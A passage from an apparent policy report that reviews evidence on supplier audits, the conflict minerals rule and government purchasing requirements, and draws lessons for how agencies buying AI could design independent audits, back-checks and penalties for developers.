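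The effects differed greatly between factories, which the averages don't show. Boudreau split the factories by how often managers had met workers to discuss production before the trial, as a rough measure of management quality. Compliance rose by 0.36 standard deviations in the better-managed half and by only 0.08 in the other. Safety followed the same pattern, but that difference could be due to chance. In the worse-managed factories, workers' job satisfaction and mental well-being declined at first. These Bangladeshi results are consistent with Crilly and colleagues' interviews, which suggested that some firms fail to follow their policies because they are disorganised. The threat of lost orders had little effect on compliance in the worse-managed factories, which may not have known how to respond.

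The Alliance's records were often wrong. Boudreau's team found that 13 of the 36 committees that had gone through the programme by the second visit had not assessed risks, although the Alliance had recorded that they had. In a couple of these factories somebody had falsified the record, and in a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee. The Alliance, a coalition of buyers, ran this monitoring itself, so the errors can't be explained by factories choosing a lenient auditor. But much of its evidence came from documents that the factories sent in, and Boudreau's team caught the errors by visiting the factories and interviewing people separately.

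### Government inspectors in California

Government inspectors don't depend on any buyer and have no client to lose. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that received random safety inspections with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury compensation costs. The researchers found no damage to sales, credit ratings, employment or wages.

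The California study is better evidence about harm than the Bangladeshi trial because it measured injuries and compensation costs, which matter more directly than a safety checklist. It shows that an ordinary visit from an independent inspector can make a workplace safer, but not whether employers responded to the fear of fines or learned about hazards they had missed. It also doesn't show that government inspection works better than pressure from buyers, since the two studies measured different things in very different countries. Bangladesh's government was barely enforcing its committee law, so buyers there were doing enforcement work that government inspectors already did in California.

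### What factory audit records show

Most companies that audit their suppliers keep records but don't run experiments. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers worldwide. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when someone on the team had audited that supplier before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

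The finding about payment agrees with the Gujarat trial, but on its own it would be much less convincing. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from those that don't, and a supplier that has met the same auditors before may really have fixed some problems. The records contain only what the auditors wrote down, with no back-checks to establish what they should have written. The findings about training and experience are harder to dismiss, and they suggest that even honest auditors can miss problems, which the Gujarat reform did not address.

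An accurate audit changes a supplier's behaviour only if the result has consequences for the supplier. In *Does Compliance Pay?*, Distelhorst and Locke (2018) used data from over 2,000 factories in 36 countries and found that becoming compliant with labour and environmental standards was associated with a 4% increase in annual purchases, with a plausible range of 1% to 7%. Clothing factories accounted for most of the effect. Even so, roughly 80% of the factories were non-compliant, and Distelhorst suggested to The Brown Daily Herald (*University study suggests compliance with labor standards benefits companies*, 2018) that 4% may be too little to persuade them to comply.

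For example, suppose a factory sells $5 million of clothes a year to a retailer and keeps 10% as profit. A 4% increase in orders would add $200,000 in sales and $20,000 in profit. If meeting the standards means hiring more workers to cut overtime, $20,000 won't cover much of the cost.

Some buyers may not offer even this reward. Amengual, Distelhorst and Tobin (2019), in *Global Purchasing as Labor Regulation*, matched audits with purchase orders at a clothing and equipment retailer with a strong reputation on labour conditions. The retailer persuaded factories to improve and dropped some of the worst. But factories that improved did not get more orders, and if anything the ones that got worse did. This was because the retailer's relationships with its suppliers were too inflexible for it to move orders in response to an audit, and apparently not because bad factories were cheaper.

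The threat of losing the customer altogether seems to work better. In *Cooperation and punishment in managing social performance*, Amengual and Distelhorst (2025) studied suppliers to the clothing company Gap, which graded them on labour standards. They compared factories that narrowly failed with factories that narrowly passed. The two groups were nearly alike, so any later difference between them was probably due to the grade.

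Until mid-2016, Gap responded to a factory's failing audit grade by expressing displeasure and helping it fix its problems. After that, Gap also warned failing factories that they could lose its business. *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards*, a working paper by Amengual and Distelhorst (2020), covers over a thousand of Gap's supplier factories between 2010 and 2019. It estimates that a failing grade had almost no effect before the warnings began, but afterwards made a factory 22 percentage points less likely to fail later. Separate inspections by a programme of the International Labour Organization and the International Finance Corporation confirmed the improvement, so factories weren't just getting better at passing Gap's audits.

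At Gap, help without a threat had no measurable effect, although many researchers had come to favour cooperation over threats because they thought threats destroy the trust suppliers need to learn. The factories that improved most under the threat included those with longer relationships with Gap, which suggests that cooperation helps when backed by a penalty. Factories facing more competition for Gap's orders also improved more.

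For a government buyer, these results favour a floor over a discriminator. A supplier that falls below a floor loses the contract, much as a failing factory could lose Gap as a customer. A discriminator, which adds points to a bid, may be more like the 4% reward. The comparison isn't exact, because a few extra points can decide who wins an entire contract. Tillipman thinks discriminators are often more powerful at first, and that may be true when bids for a large contract are close, but the points won't affect the result if one bidder is far ahead on price or performance.

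### Ali Enterprises and the Bangladesh Accord

On 20 August 2012 the Italian inspection company RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions. Three weeks later, on 11 September, a fire there killed more than 250 people. According to Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster*, many of them died behind locked exit doors.

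ECCHR, a European human-rights law organisation, reports that RINA gave the audit to a subcontractor in Karachi, and that the German discount chain KiK was the factory's main customer and perhaps its only one. KiK therefore had strong leverage over the factory. But SA8000 certification involved the organisation that wrote the standard, an accreditation agency that oversaw the certifiers, a certifier, and the certifier's subcontractor. Only the subcontractor had looked at the building, and everyone else relied on its report.

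In *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*, the Clean Clothes Campaign accuses the auditor, RINA, of overlooking a range of safety obligations. RINA has defended its actions (Just Style, 2018). The fire doesn't prove that the auditors lied, because an exit that is open on the day of an audit can be locked the next week. But a certificate is weak evidence of fire safety if a buyer can't learn from it whether the doors are normally open. One disaster doesn't show how many certified factories are dangerous, but it does show that accreditation and an international standard didn't prevent a bad certificate.

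Nobody could make RINA pay under the scheme. In 2018, groups representing survivors and workers filed a complaint with Italy's contact point for the OECD, whose guidelines for multinational companies provide for mediation. After months of talks, RINA refused to sign an agreement that would have paid the families and required the company to improve its audits, and the mediation process had no power to compel it.

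Under the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which European buyers signed with labour unions after Rana Plaza, the buyers accepted legally binding arbitration, so a union could hold a buyer to its promises. Several American retailers refused to join because of the unions' role and the arbitration clause, as Boudreau recounts, and formed the Alliance instead. Together the two schemes oversaw 60 to 70% of the Bangladeshi garment industry, and the government was responsible for the rest.

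The Alliance inspected buildings and gave each factory a list of repairs. A quarter of the factories in Boudreau's trial had finished at least 90% of their repairs before the trial began. Stronger safety committees didn't speed up the remaining repairs, many of which were expensive. Four factories left the trial, three of them because the Alliance had suspended them for making too little progress. The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, as planned, and 22 of its 29 members joined a successor called Nirapon, which was still running in mid-2023.

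Boudreau's trial measured wages and injuries only at Alliance suppliers, so it can't show whether the Accord's binding terms made factories safer than the threat of suspension did. The argument for the Accord's design relies on the Karachi case, where there was no such agreement and the firm that issued a bad certificate could avoid responsibility. Few industries have adopted the model. Re:Structure Lab's *Cooperation and Punishment in Private Regulation of Labor Standards* describes enforceable agreements with brands as one of several alternatives to ordinary supplier audits, none of which has spread widely.

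### What an AI audit could copy

Pollution fell in Gujarat, injuries fell in California, and conditions probably became somewhat safer in the Bangladeshi factories. In all three places, someone other than the inspected firm chose and paid the inspector, inspectors checked physical conditions in person, and firms that did badly risked a penalty. The Gap records suggest that the penalty is essential, because audits and advice had no measurable effect until Gap added one.

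An agency buying AI could copy how Gujarat assigned and paid its auditors: charge every vendor a fixed fee, pool the fees to pay auditors, and choose each vendor's auditor from an approved list. This would be unusual. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no market where someone other than the audited party hired the auditor. It would also be harder than in Gujarat because only a few developers make frontier models. An auditor that upset one of them could lose a large share of its future work, so the agency would need to stop auditors from selling other services to the developers they inspect.

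AI auditors also need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when an auditor has to learn a client's books. But Short and colleagues found that auditors reported fewer violations when they returned to the same supplier, so assignments should end after a few years.

Back-checks might be easier for AI than for factories. Waste water changes from day to day, so two honest readings can differ, but an AI model can be saved and a second team can run the same tests on an identical copy. The agency would have to make sure that this copy matched the model it was using. A vendor could supply a different model for testing, just as Gujarat's factories, which knew when the auditors were coming, could have run their filters only for that day.

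Some practices can't be measured again later. If a contract requires a developer to test its model before release, a second auditor can't go back and observe the testing, but it can arrive unannounced, inspect the original test logs, and interview the engineers away from their managers. Boudreau's team held such interviews at a factory that had supplied the names of workers on its safety committee. The workers revealed that managers had told them to take part in the interviews, and that the committee still consisted entirely of managers.

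Gujarat's accuracy bonuses would need more changes. They rewarded auditors for matching the back-check, which makes sense when both are measuring the same chimney. But if one auditor gets a model to help with a cyberattack and a less skilled second team doesn't, a bonus for agreement would punish the better auditor. An agency could instead pay a bonus for each dangerous behaviour that an auditor finds and a second team can reproduce from the auditor's instructions. It would also have to pay properly for audits that find nothing, or auditors would have a reason to exaggerate.

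The penalty is the hardest part to copy. Gap could threaten its suppliers because other factories could make the same clothes, and its threats worked best where competition was strongest. An agency that depends on one of a few frontier models can't easily threaten to leave. Smaller penalties, such as withholding part of a payment until the vendor fixes a problem, would be more believable. They should also apply to moderate failures, because Gujarat's regulator mostly spared factories slightly over the limit, which gave them little reason to improve.

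An agency should be careful about penalising vendors for the number of incidents they report. In Bangladesh, the factories with stronger committees recorded more minor injuries, even though their workers visited the clinic less often. An AI vendor that looks harder for accidents will probably report more of them too, and if an agency cancels its contract for this, other vendors will learn to stop looking.

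## What the conflict minerals rule did in the Congo and in company filings

A phone maker can't visit the source of the tin in its solder as easily as the clothing companies could visit their factories in Bangladesh. The tin may pass from a miner with a shovel through traders, an exporter, a smelter and several component makers. Since 2014, an American rule has made companies ask whether such metal comes from the war-torn east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They must report what they find, but the rule doesn't restrict what they buy. Many changed what they bought anyway, and economists have measured the violence around the mines before and after.

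### From the mine to the filing

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law mostly about banks, covers gold and the "3Ts": tin, tantalum and tungsten. Armed groups in eastern Congo took a cut from the mines, and Congress hoped that scrutiny of the buyers would reduce that income. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, wrote the detailed rule in 2012. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, sets out what a company has to do:

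1. It works out whether it makes products, or pays others to make them, that need any of the four metals.
2. It makes a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry" into whether the metal came from the Congo or one of nine neighbouring countries. In practice it sends its suppliers a questionnaire.
3. If it has reason to think the metal may have come from there, and not from scrap, it investigates the source and the chain of custody.
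4. It files a form with the SEC every year, and adds a fuller report if the investigation leaves open the possibility that the metal came from the region.

Checks on where minerals came from focus on the smelter. *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2024) explains that ore carries traces of the surrounding rock, which can show its origin, and that melting destroys them. A limited number of smelters also process the world's supply, while the Congo has an estimated 4,000 to 5,000 mines for these minerals and a single manufacturer may have about 1,000 suppliers. A company that knows which smelters its metal came from, and trusts someone's inspection of them, doesn't have to trace each component back to a mine.

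The courts and SEC staff have weakened the rule. It originally required companies to name any products they had not found to be "DRC conflict free". In April 2014 a federal appeals court held that this requirement violated the First Amendment, but left most of the rule in place. SEC staff then advised that companies need not label their products, and need an independent audit only if they choose to call a product conflict free. In 2017 the staff added that they would not recommend enforcement against companies that left out the investigation in step 3. That advice doesn't bind the commissioners, but some companies have taken it to mean that nobody will punish them for skipping the investigation.

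The law firm Skadden reminded companies in *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026) that they still had to file and that the partial relief from enforcement remained in effect. The day after the deadline, the chairman and vice-chairman of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) urged President Trump in a letter to end, revise or waive the requirement.

### Buyers left before the reports began

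The largest change in purchasing came three years before any company had to file. In 2011 two coalitions of electronics companies, whose members included Apple, HP, Dell, Microsoft, Motorola and Nokia, announced that they had stopped buying from smelters that couldn't prove their minerals were unconnected to the conflict. Malaysia Smelting Corporation, which had bought up to 80% of eastern Congo's tin, then stopped buying there, according to *More legislation, more violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018).

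The companies could afford to stop buying minerals from the Congo, which supplied a tiny share of the world's tin, tungsten and gold, and about 15% of its coltan, the ore of tantalum. Suppose a smelter buys $10 million of tin ore a year, 5% of it from eastern Congo, and ore from elsewhere costs 4% more. Replacing the Congolese ore would cost it an extra $20,000 a year. If proving that no militia profits from the remote Congolese mines costs $200,000, the smelter will switch suppliers, even if every mine it buys from is clean. These figures are invented, but the real companies faced a similar choice.

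Up to 16% of Congolese people depended on artisanal mining (small-scale digging with little machinery). Official exports of the 3Ts fell sharply between 2010 and 2012. Smuggling could explain some of the drop, but satellite images also showed forest clearance slowing around 3T mines and not around gold mines. Chinese buyers, whom the American law didn't cover, kept buying 3T ore at a very large discount. A Rwandan mining minister later told Congress that the result was an "Africa-free" market instead of a conflict-free one.

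### Estimates of the effect on violence

Parker and Vadheim (2017), in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, made the first rigorous estimate of the policy's effect on local violence. Stoop and colleagues repeated the analysis with more than three times as many mines and three more years of data. Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues (2026), in *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence*, extended it to 2022. All three studies compare targeted and untargeted parts of eastern Congo before and after the law passed in July 2010. Baik and colleagues used a different comparison and a later starting date, and got more favourable results.

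| Study | Years | What it compares | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parker and Vadheim | 2004–2012 | Targeted and other territories of eastern Congo | Looting of civilians at least 143% more likely; more battles where there was gold |
| Stoop and colleagues | 2004–2015 | The same, with 2,282 mines instead of 659 | With an average number of gold mines, battles 44% more likely, looting 51%, violence against civilians 28% |
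| Rockmore and colleagues | 2004–2022 | More and less exposed territories of eastern Congo | With an average number of gold mines, violent events 69% more likely; no clear effect around 3T mines |
| Baik and colleagues | 2010–2019 | Mining and other areas, in the ten countries under the rule and the rest of Africa | About 35% fewer conflicts in the mining areas under the rule, relative to other areas |

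Stoop and colleagues counted 27 of eastern Congo's 70 territories as targeted. They controlled for lasting differences between territories, region-wide events in each month, rainfall and world mineral prices. Before the law, a targeted territory had a 12.7% chance of a battle in any month. Afterwards, every ten gold mines in a territory added 1.2 percentage points to that chance. The average targeted territory had 46.8 gold mines, so its chance rose by about 5.6 points, or 44%.

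Parker and Vadheim use the economist Mancur Olson's idea of the stationary bandit to explain why cutting off militias' income would make them more violent. A militia that taxes a mine every week has a reason to let the miners work in peace. If buyers stop wanting the ore, that reason disappears, and the militia can rob the surrounding villages or fight another group for a gold mine. Gold is easy to smuggle and hard to trace, and it goes mostly to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia that the American rule doesn't reach.

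Unemployment may have added to the violence. According to GAO, a 2023 study by the economist Jeffrey Bloem found 42 to 51% fewer workers at the 3T mines that surveyors visited, and estimated that the law roughly doubled the probability of conflict in the Congo through 2016. Bloem suggests that miners without work had more reason to join armed groups. Stoop and colleagues also found more riots, though that result was only marginally significant over the longer period.

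The loss of mining income may have caused deaths in other ways. Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea linked the law to higher infant mortality near the affected mines. UW–Madison CALS, the agricultural college where they worked, describes the two Parker studies together as evidence that requiring manufacturers to report affected both violence and health in the Congo.

GAO found that the law had no likely effect on the number of violent events in eight neighbouring countries. It compared them with weighted combinations of other poor countries to estimate what would have happened without the law.

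Three of these studies share a method and a source of conflict data. Rockmore and colleagues use the same period and model as GAO's 2024 analysis, and Rockmore's coauthor Ryan Vaughan worked at GAO. Their matching results are therefore better counted as one.

### Why the estimates differ

From September 2010 to March 2011, President Joseph Kabila of the Congo banned all artisanal mining in three eastern provinces. Those provinces contain 22 of the 27 territories that Stoop and colleagues counted as targeted by the American law. Comparing the 27 territories with the rest therefore can't cleanly separate the law's effects from the ban's. Parker and Vadheim treat the two policies together in an earlier draft (2014).

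How much this matters depends on why Kabila imposed the ban. Rockmore and colleagues treat it as one of the responses to the American law, so they count the damage it did as part of the law's effect. But Stoop and colleagues cite scholars who think the government used concern about conflict minerals as a pretext for moving artisanal miners off land that industrial companies wanted. If Kabila would have found another pretext without the law, the studies' estimates of the law's effect include some harm that his own policy would have caused anyway.

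The ban is unlikely to explain everything. It lasted six months, and electronics companies withdrew as it ended. The ban also covered gold, whereas the withdrawal mainly affected tin, tantalum and tungsten (the 3Ts). A shift of fighting towards gold therefore fits the withdrawal better, although gold was also easier to smuggle past a ban.

Rebellions make the longer studies harder to interpret. The rebel group M23 captured the capital of North Kivu, a targeted province, in 2012 and returned to war in late 2021. The UN's experts say it had Rwandan military support. The studies' controls can't remove the effect of a war fought mainly in targeted territory, which could make the law look worse than it was. The militia CODECO emerged in 2017 in Ituri province, most of which counts as untargeted, and its attacks would make the law look better. Nobody can say with confidence which distortion is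 larger over the whole period.

Much of the difference between Baik and colleagues' findings and the others' comes from the choice of starting date. Baik and colleagues compare the years before and after the first filings in 2014, because they want to measure what the reporting itself added and because companies could trace little at first. Rockmore and colleagues object that all the "before" years fall in or after 2010, when buyers were already leaving. Suppose a mining area had 100 violent incidents a year before the law, 150 during the withdrawal, and 110 once companies had set up ways to buy traceable ore. Violence would have fallen by 27% from its level during the withdrawal but would still be 10% higher than before the law. Congress would need the comparison with the years before the law to judge whether it had made people safer.

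The 35% figure also comes from areas with large industrial mines, because the data covering all of Africa don't include small ones. Armed groups interfere more with artisanal mines. In eastern Congo, Baik and colleagues found less conflict after 2014 in artisanal mining areas where the 3Ts were common, and weak evidence of more conflict where gold was common. Rockmore and colleagues point out that the main conflict database began drawing heavily on a new local monitor. The share of recorded events in eastern Congo that came only from this monitor rose from 6% in 2017 to 38% in 2018. Better recording makes violence seem to rise, so it can't explain the fall around 3T mines, though it could have contributed to the weak evidence of an increase around gold mines.

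The unfavourable studies' findings are closer to those of Baik and colleagues than the headlines suggest. None found a clear longer-run increase in violence linked to the number of 3T mines. Stoop and colleagues found slightly less looting where there were more 3T mines, but they suspect this was because people had moved away to the gold fields. GAO found less violence in the targeted territories with the fewest and the most 3T mines, but not in 3T territories generally. The evidence that fighting spread around gold mines is stronger, since even Baik and colleagues are inclined to accept it.

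The House letter cites Parker and Vadheim, GAO and reports of ruined miners, but it leaves out Baik and colleagues, which weakens its case for repeal. The case is also weaker because much of the measured damage came from buyers leaving in a hurry around 2011, and ending the filings in 2026 wouldn't undo that. Repeal might save companies money, but it might also remove smelters' reason to submit to inspection.

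### What companies managed to find out

Baik and colleagues cite several studies, including Kim and Davis (2016), which found that most companies couldn't determine in the first year of filing whether their products contained minerals from the conflict region. Long supply chains were a large part of the problem.

GAO (2016) estimated from the 2015 filings that, after investigating, 67% of companies still couldn't confirm where their minerals came from and about 97% couldn't say whether the minerals had benefited armed groups. In the 2023 filings, 62% of the companies that investigated still couldn't establish the origin, which is not a clear improvement because GAO's samples have a margin of error of up to ten points. The share that could say something about whether their minerals had benefited armed groups had risen to 15%.

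All of those companies said that their minerals had not benefited armed groups, which is hard to reconcile with conditions at the mines. The International Peace Information Service, a Belgian research group, visited 829 mines in eastern Congo between 2021 and 2023 and found soldiers, militias or armed criminals interfering at 35% of the 3T sites and 55% of the gold sites. These companies may have bought only from mines without such interference. Companies that learned their minerals had benefited armed groups may also have found it easier to say that they couldn't tell.

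The rule gives companies a reason not to find out where their metal comes from. A company that learns its metal may come from the Congo has to do extra work, while one that reports uncertainty can go on buying as before. A company that calls its product conflict free has to pay for an audit, and in GAO's sample of 100 filings from 2023 no company did so. Of the 1,017 companies that filed that year, seven submitted an independent audit. The number of companies filing had dropped from 1,321 in 2014, partly because some merged or left the stock market, and perhaps partly because some expected no penalty for not filing.

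More encouragingly, the share of filers that said after their first inquiry that their minerals might have come from the Congo or its neighbours rose from 29% in 2015 to 47% in 2023. Either more companies were buying from the region again or more of them knew that they were, and each would be an improvement on 2011.

### Smelter audits and tagged bags

Nearly all companies rely partly on supplier questionnaires to prepare their reports, but 43% of the 2023 filers reported incomplete or inaccurate answers. Some suppliers list every smelter for all their products, including ones the filer never bought.

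An estimated 79% of filers also use the results of smelter audits. The Responsible Minerals Initiative, an industry body, runs the largest audit programme. It sends outside assessors to check how smelters buy their ore and publishes a list of the smelters that pass. Manufacturers can check the smelters their suppliers name against this list.

The best evidence that the rule spread a practice comes from Baik and colleagues, who counted the smelters named in company filings from 2014 to 2018 and found that the certified share gradually rose. After a smelter was certified, more companies bought from it, directly or through suppliers. Companies whose filings were downloaded more often moved further towards certified smelters. This suggests that they cared about who was reading, although companies already under pressure may attract more readers anyway.

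A smelter's auditor sees only the ore that arrives and its paperwork. For the 3Ts, that paperwork often begins with a numbered tag, which an agent attaches to a bag of ore at a mine that inspectors have approved. The dominant tagging scheme is the tin industry's ITSCI. In April 2022 the campaign group Global Witness accused it of allowing ore from unapproved mines, some of them occupied by armed groups, to be tagged as if it came from approved ones. ITSCI denied facilitating fraud. But UN investigators have separately reported that smugglers use tagging schemes' documents to pass off illicit ore, so the weakness exists whether or not ITSCI knew about it. A smelter that receives falsely tagged ore can still pass its audit, and many companies can then report it as clean in their filings, much as the Karachi factory received an international certificate based on one subcontractor's visit.

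Tagging can also reveal problems that a buyer can't learn about from a supplier's questionnaire. One organisation that runs such a scheme in the Congo, Rwanda and Burundi recorded 1,613 alleged incidents in a single year and classed 159 as highly serious.

In a 2020 comparison of similar mining areas, households in areas with tagging reported less interference by undisciplined soldiers and more visits from state mining agents, but they didn't feel safer. The US State Department reported in 2017 that the reforms had reduced the presence of armed groups around 3T mines. Some of the improvement came from industrial companies taking over sites and bringing their own guards.

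Some of these gains have since been lost. UN investigators reported in December 2023 that controls on 3T minerals had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu, and by mid-2024 M23 was among the groups controlling the trade there. Recorded battles in eastern Congo rose from 277 in 2016 to 1,450 in 2021, partly because recording improved. About 6.7 million people were displaced within the country at the end of 2023. RealClearWorld's *Mineral Trade Did Not Cause Conflict in the Congo* (2025), an opinion piece critical of the rule, notes that thousands more died in fighting in early 2025.

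Defenders of the rule can fairly reply that no reporting requirement could have stopped this war. The experts GAO interviewed said that minerals help sustain the fighting but aren't its main cause, pointing to land disputes, ethnic tension, corruption and interference by neighbouring states. Armed groups also have other income. M23 made about $27,000 a month by taxing people who carried goods through one border crossing. Judging the rule by the total level of violence is therefore a harsh test, but Congress did say it wanted peace and security.

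The European Union's regulation, in force since January 2021, applies to a narrower set of firms than the US rule: those that import the metals and ores themselves, above certain quantities. They must meet the sourcing standards of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The duty therefore falls on firms close to the smelter instead of on a thousand makers of finished goods. The regulation also covers a broader area than the US rule, since it applies to high-risk areas anywhere in the world. An importer can't avoid it by switching from the Congo to another conflict zone, but can still avoid the burden by buying only from peaceful countries.

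### Finding the smelter in the AI supply chain

Frontier model developers are the closest equivalent in AI to smelters, because a few of them supply the models inside many products. If 50 agencies each ask 20 integrators about safety testing, they will collect 1,000 questionnaires about perhaps half a dozen models. They would learn more from one thorough assessment of each model. Flow-down clauses could then require integrators only to name the model they use and show that it is on the list of assessed models.

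The American minerals rule placed no duty on most smelters. They agreed to audits because customers asked, and some later withdrew, arguing that their direct customers didn't have to report. An AI buyer would do better to make the developer's own assessment a condition of sale than to hope that several resellers will pass the demand up to the developer. Since every product would rely on the same few assessments, a mistake in one would spread as widely as a false tag. The unannounced repeat checks that worked in Gujarat would therefore be most valuable for these assessments.

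Some AI, such as open-weight models that integrators run themselves, will bypass any such checkpoint, as gold did. If assessed models become more expensive or harder to buy, some customers will switch to unassessed ones. A buyer can prevent this within its own contracts by applying the condition to every model, whatever its source, but it can't control what other customers buy.

### When leaving is cheaper than improving

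The electronics companies left the Congo, though they had no duty to, because staying exposed them to blame and expense, while helping a mine to improve earned them little. A government department that has to answer for its AI vendors' safety will be similarly tempted to switch to a large developer with cleaner paperwork instead of working with a small one whose tests have uncovered a problem.

Customers are sometimes right to switch, because a reckless developer should lose business and its staff can find other work more easily than Congolese miners can. But a developer that loses its careful customers may keep selling to less careful ones, as the mines sold to buyers outside the rule, and customers with safety standards would then have no influence over it.

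The operations researchers Kalkanci and Plambeck reached a related conclusion from a formal model. Compulsory disclosure can discourage companies from learning about their suppliers and helping them improve, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Costs and Benefits of Supply Chain Transparency*. Disclosure works better when suppliers face high enough penalties for the harm they do. For AI, this favours penalising the developer that skipped its tests over embarrassing the agency that bought its AI model.

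Central African governments' own scheme for certifying mines offers a more practical remedy. Inspectors grade a mine green if it meets every standard and red if it has serious faults, such as the presence of an armed group. A red mine can't sell for at least six months. A mine with lesser faults is graded yellow and can keep exporting, but its operator has six months to fix them. An agency could likewise keep buying from an AI developer that reports a moderate failure while the developer carries out an agreed repair. The agency would have to check the repair at the deadline. In the Congo, inspectors visited only about two-thirds of the artisanal mines between 2017 and 2021, and found return visits hard to arrange.

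## What government purchasing rules changed in buildings, hiring and computer security

The conflict minerals rule covered listed companies whether or not they sold to the government. A purchasing requirement binds only firms that want a public contract, so it affects the rest of an industry only through spillover. Economists have looked for spillover among property developers in California and employers with federal contracts. Computer security is closer to AI, but the evidence there is weaker.

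### Green buildings in California

In the 2000s, some Californian cities began requiring new municipal buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design), a certificate from the non-profit US Green Building Council. A building earns points towards the certificate for features ranging from bicycle racks to the clean-up of polluted land. Irvine's 2005 rule, for example, covered new public buildings of more than 5,000 square feet. The cities' rules did not apply to private developers.

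In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) examined whether private developers also adopted LEED in cities whose rules covered only government buildings. Cities with a rule were larger, richer, better educated and greener than the rest, so a direct comparison would have been misleading. Simcoe and Toffel matched 26 cities that had adopted a rule by 2008 with 180 that had not, using population and the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough measure of environmental preferences. The matched groups also turned out to be similar in income, education and solar installations. They excluded seven cities whose rules also covered private buildings and the four largest cities, which had no comparable matches.

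For each year a city's rule had been in force, developers there registered about 2.1 more private buildings for LEED than developers in the matched cities. That is roughly 30% of the average total of 7.4 buildings for the whole period.

The main weakness of this result is that a council keen on green public buildings may also have helped green private ones, for instance by speeding up their permits. To address this, Simcoe and Toffel looked at 80 cities that had no rule but bordered a city with one. Planners there had no policy of their own to promote, but private registrations still exceeded those in matched cities by 0.15 buildings a year, or 12% of the average total. When the researchers compared the same cities before and after a rule, they found a clear effect in the neighbouring cities, but the effect in the adopting cities was positive and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The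 evidence that some spillover occurred is therefore stronger than the evidence for the 30% figure.

Simcoe and Toffel think the rules broke a deadlock. Developers hesitated to build to LEED while few local architects and contractors knew the standard, and few wanted to learn it while demand was low. A city that promised to buy LEED buildings gave architects and contractors a reason to learn. Adopting cities gained about nine more LEED-accredited professionals a year than matched cities, though this result was only marginally statistically significant. These professionals also worked elsewhere, since the typical building site was 28 miles from its architect's or contractor's office.

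Two other explanations fit the data less well. The rules did not have more effect in greener cities, as they should have if they had worked by making people aware of LEED. Nor was the effect greatest in small cities with little competition, as it should have been if the rules had worked by making existing suppliers cheaper.

LEED was unusually easy to spread. Other studies found that certified buildings rented for 3 to 5% more, while the extra design and paperwork cost about $30,000 for a typical project, excluding the cost of any pricier materials. Government was also a large customer, paying for about a quarter of all maintenance and repair construction. Simcoe and Toffel warn against assuming the same result where government buys little or the practice brings its adopters few benefits.

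They also measured registrations, which record a developer's intention to seek a certificate, rather than energy use. One engineering study found that 121 certified projects used 25 to 30% less energy than the national average for comparable projects, but the owners of the certified projects had volunteered the data.

### Hiring by federal contractors

A 1965 executive order required federal contractors to act against employment discrimination. A firm with at least 50 employees and a contract worth $50,000 or more had to compare its workforce with the qualified people available locally and set goals for employing more people from any underrepresented group. It had to write a yearly plan for each of its workplaces, including those that did no government work.

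Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, used employers' reports from 1978 to 2004 to follow workplaces as their firms gained and lost federal contracts. The main sample had 36,030 workplaces, and the comparison group was workplaces that never appeared as contractors. Before the first contract, the Black share of employees moved in parallel in the two groups. Five years after the first contract, the share had risen 0.8 percentage points more at the contractors than in the comparison group. That is one or two additional Black employees in a workplace of 170 people, the average size in the sample.

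The Black share of employees kept rising after the obligation ended. It grew by about another 0.8 percentage points in the five years after a workplace was last a contractor, and the difference was still visible more than a decade later. Miller argues that the rule pushed employers to invest in finding and judging applicants, through trained personnel staff, job tests, and links with schools and employment agencies. Once an employer has paid for these, it has little reason to give them up. Miller's evidence for this is only suggestive, and managers may instead have changed their minds about Black applicants after working with more Black employees.

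Firms don't win and lose contracts at random, which is the main threat to this conclusion. A contract also changes a firm in other ways, most obviously by making it grow. But growth is a poor explanation for the rise in the Black share of employees, because that share did not fall back when workplaces shrank after losing their contracts. If former contractors had kept up their efforts in the hope of new federal work, those that did win another contract should have kept them up more than the others, but Miller found no such difference.

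These gains came despite weak enforcement. By 2001 officials had barred only 43 of more than 500,000 contractors from federal business, and had let about 60% of the 43 back in. In 2004 they reviewed about 1% of the covered workplaces. The theory of faking predicts that a rule enforced this weakly will achieve almost nothing. Reviews may still have had some effect, because Miller found larger gains at firms with several workplaces, which were historically more likely to be reviewed.

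Later evidence is much less favourable. Amano-Patiño, Aramburu and Contractor (2022), in *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, studied firms that came under the same rule between 2001 and 2014. They found no positive effect on the share of Black workers, other protected groups or earnings. At workplaces that officials audited, they found a disconnect between complying with the law as written and making changes that affected the workforce.

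Amano-Patiño and colleagues show that there was still room for the rule to have an effect, which counts against the explanation that employers had already made the easy improvements by 2001. Perhaps employers had learned over the years what satisfied an auditor. The later study also found that firms with better prospects were more likely to come under the rule. If that was already true in Miller's period, it could have inflated the earlier estimate. However, Miller's contractors and non-contractors had almost identical Black shares beforehand, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

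President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Miller's results suggest that employers who changed their methods under the order may keep the new ones, but the results give no reason to expect lasting effects among employers who only wrote plans.

### Britain's Cyber Essentials certificate

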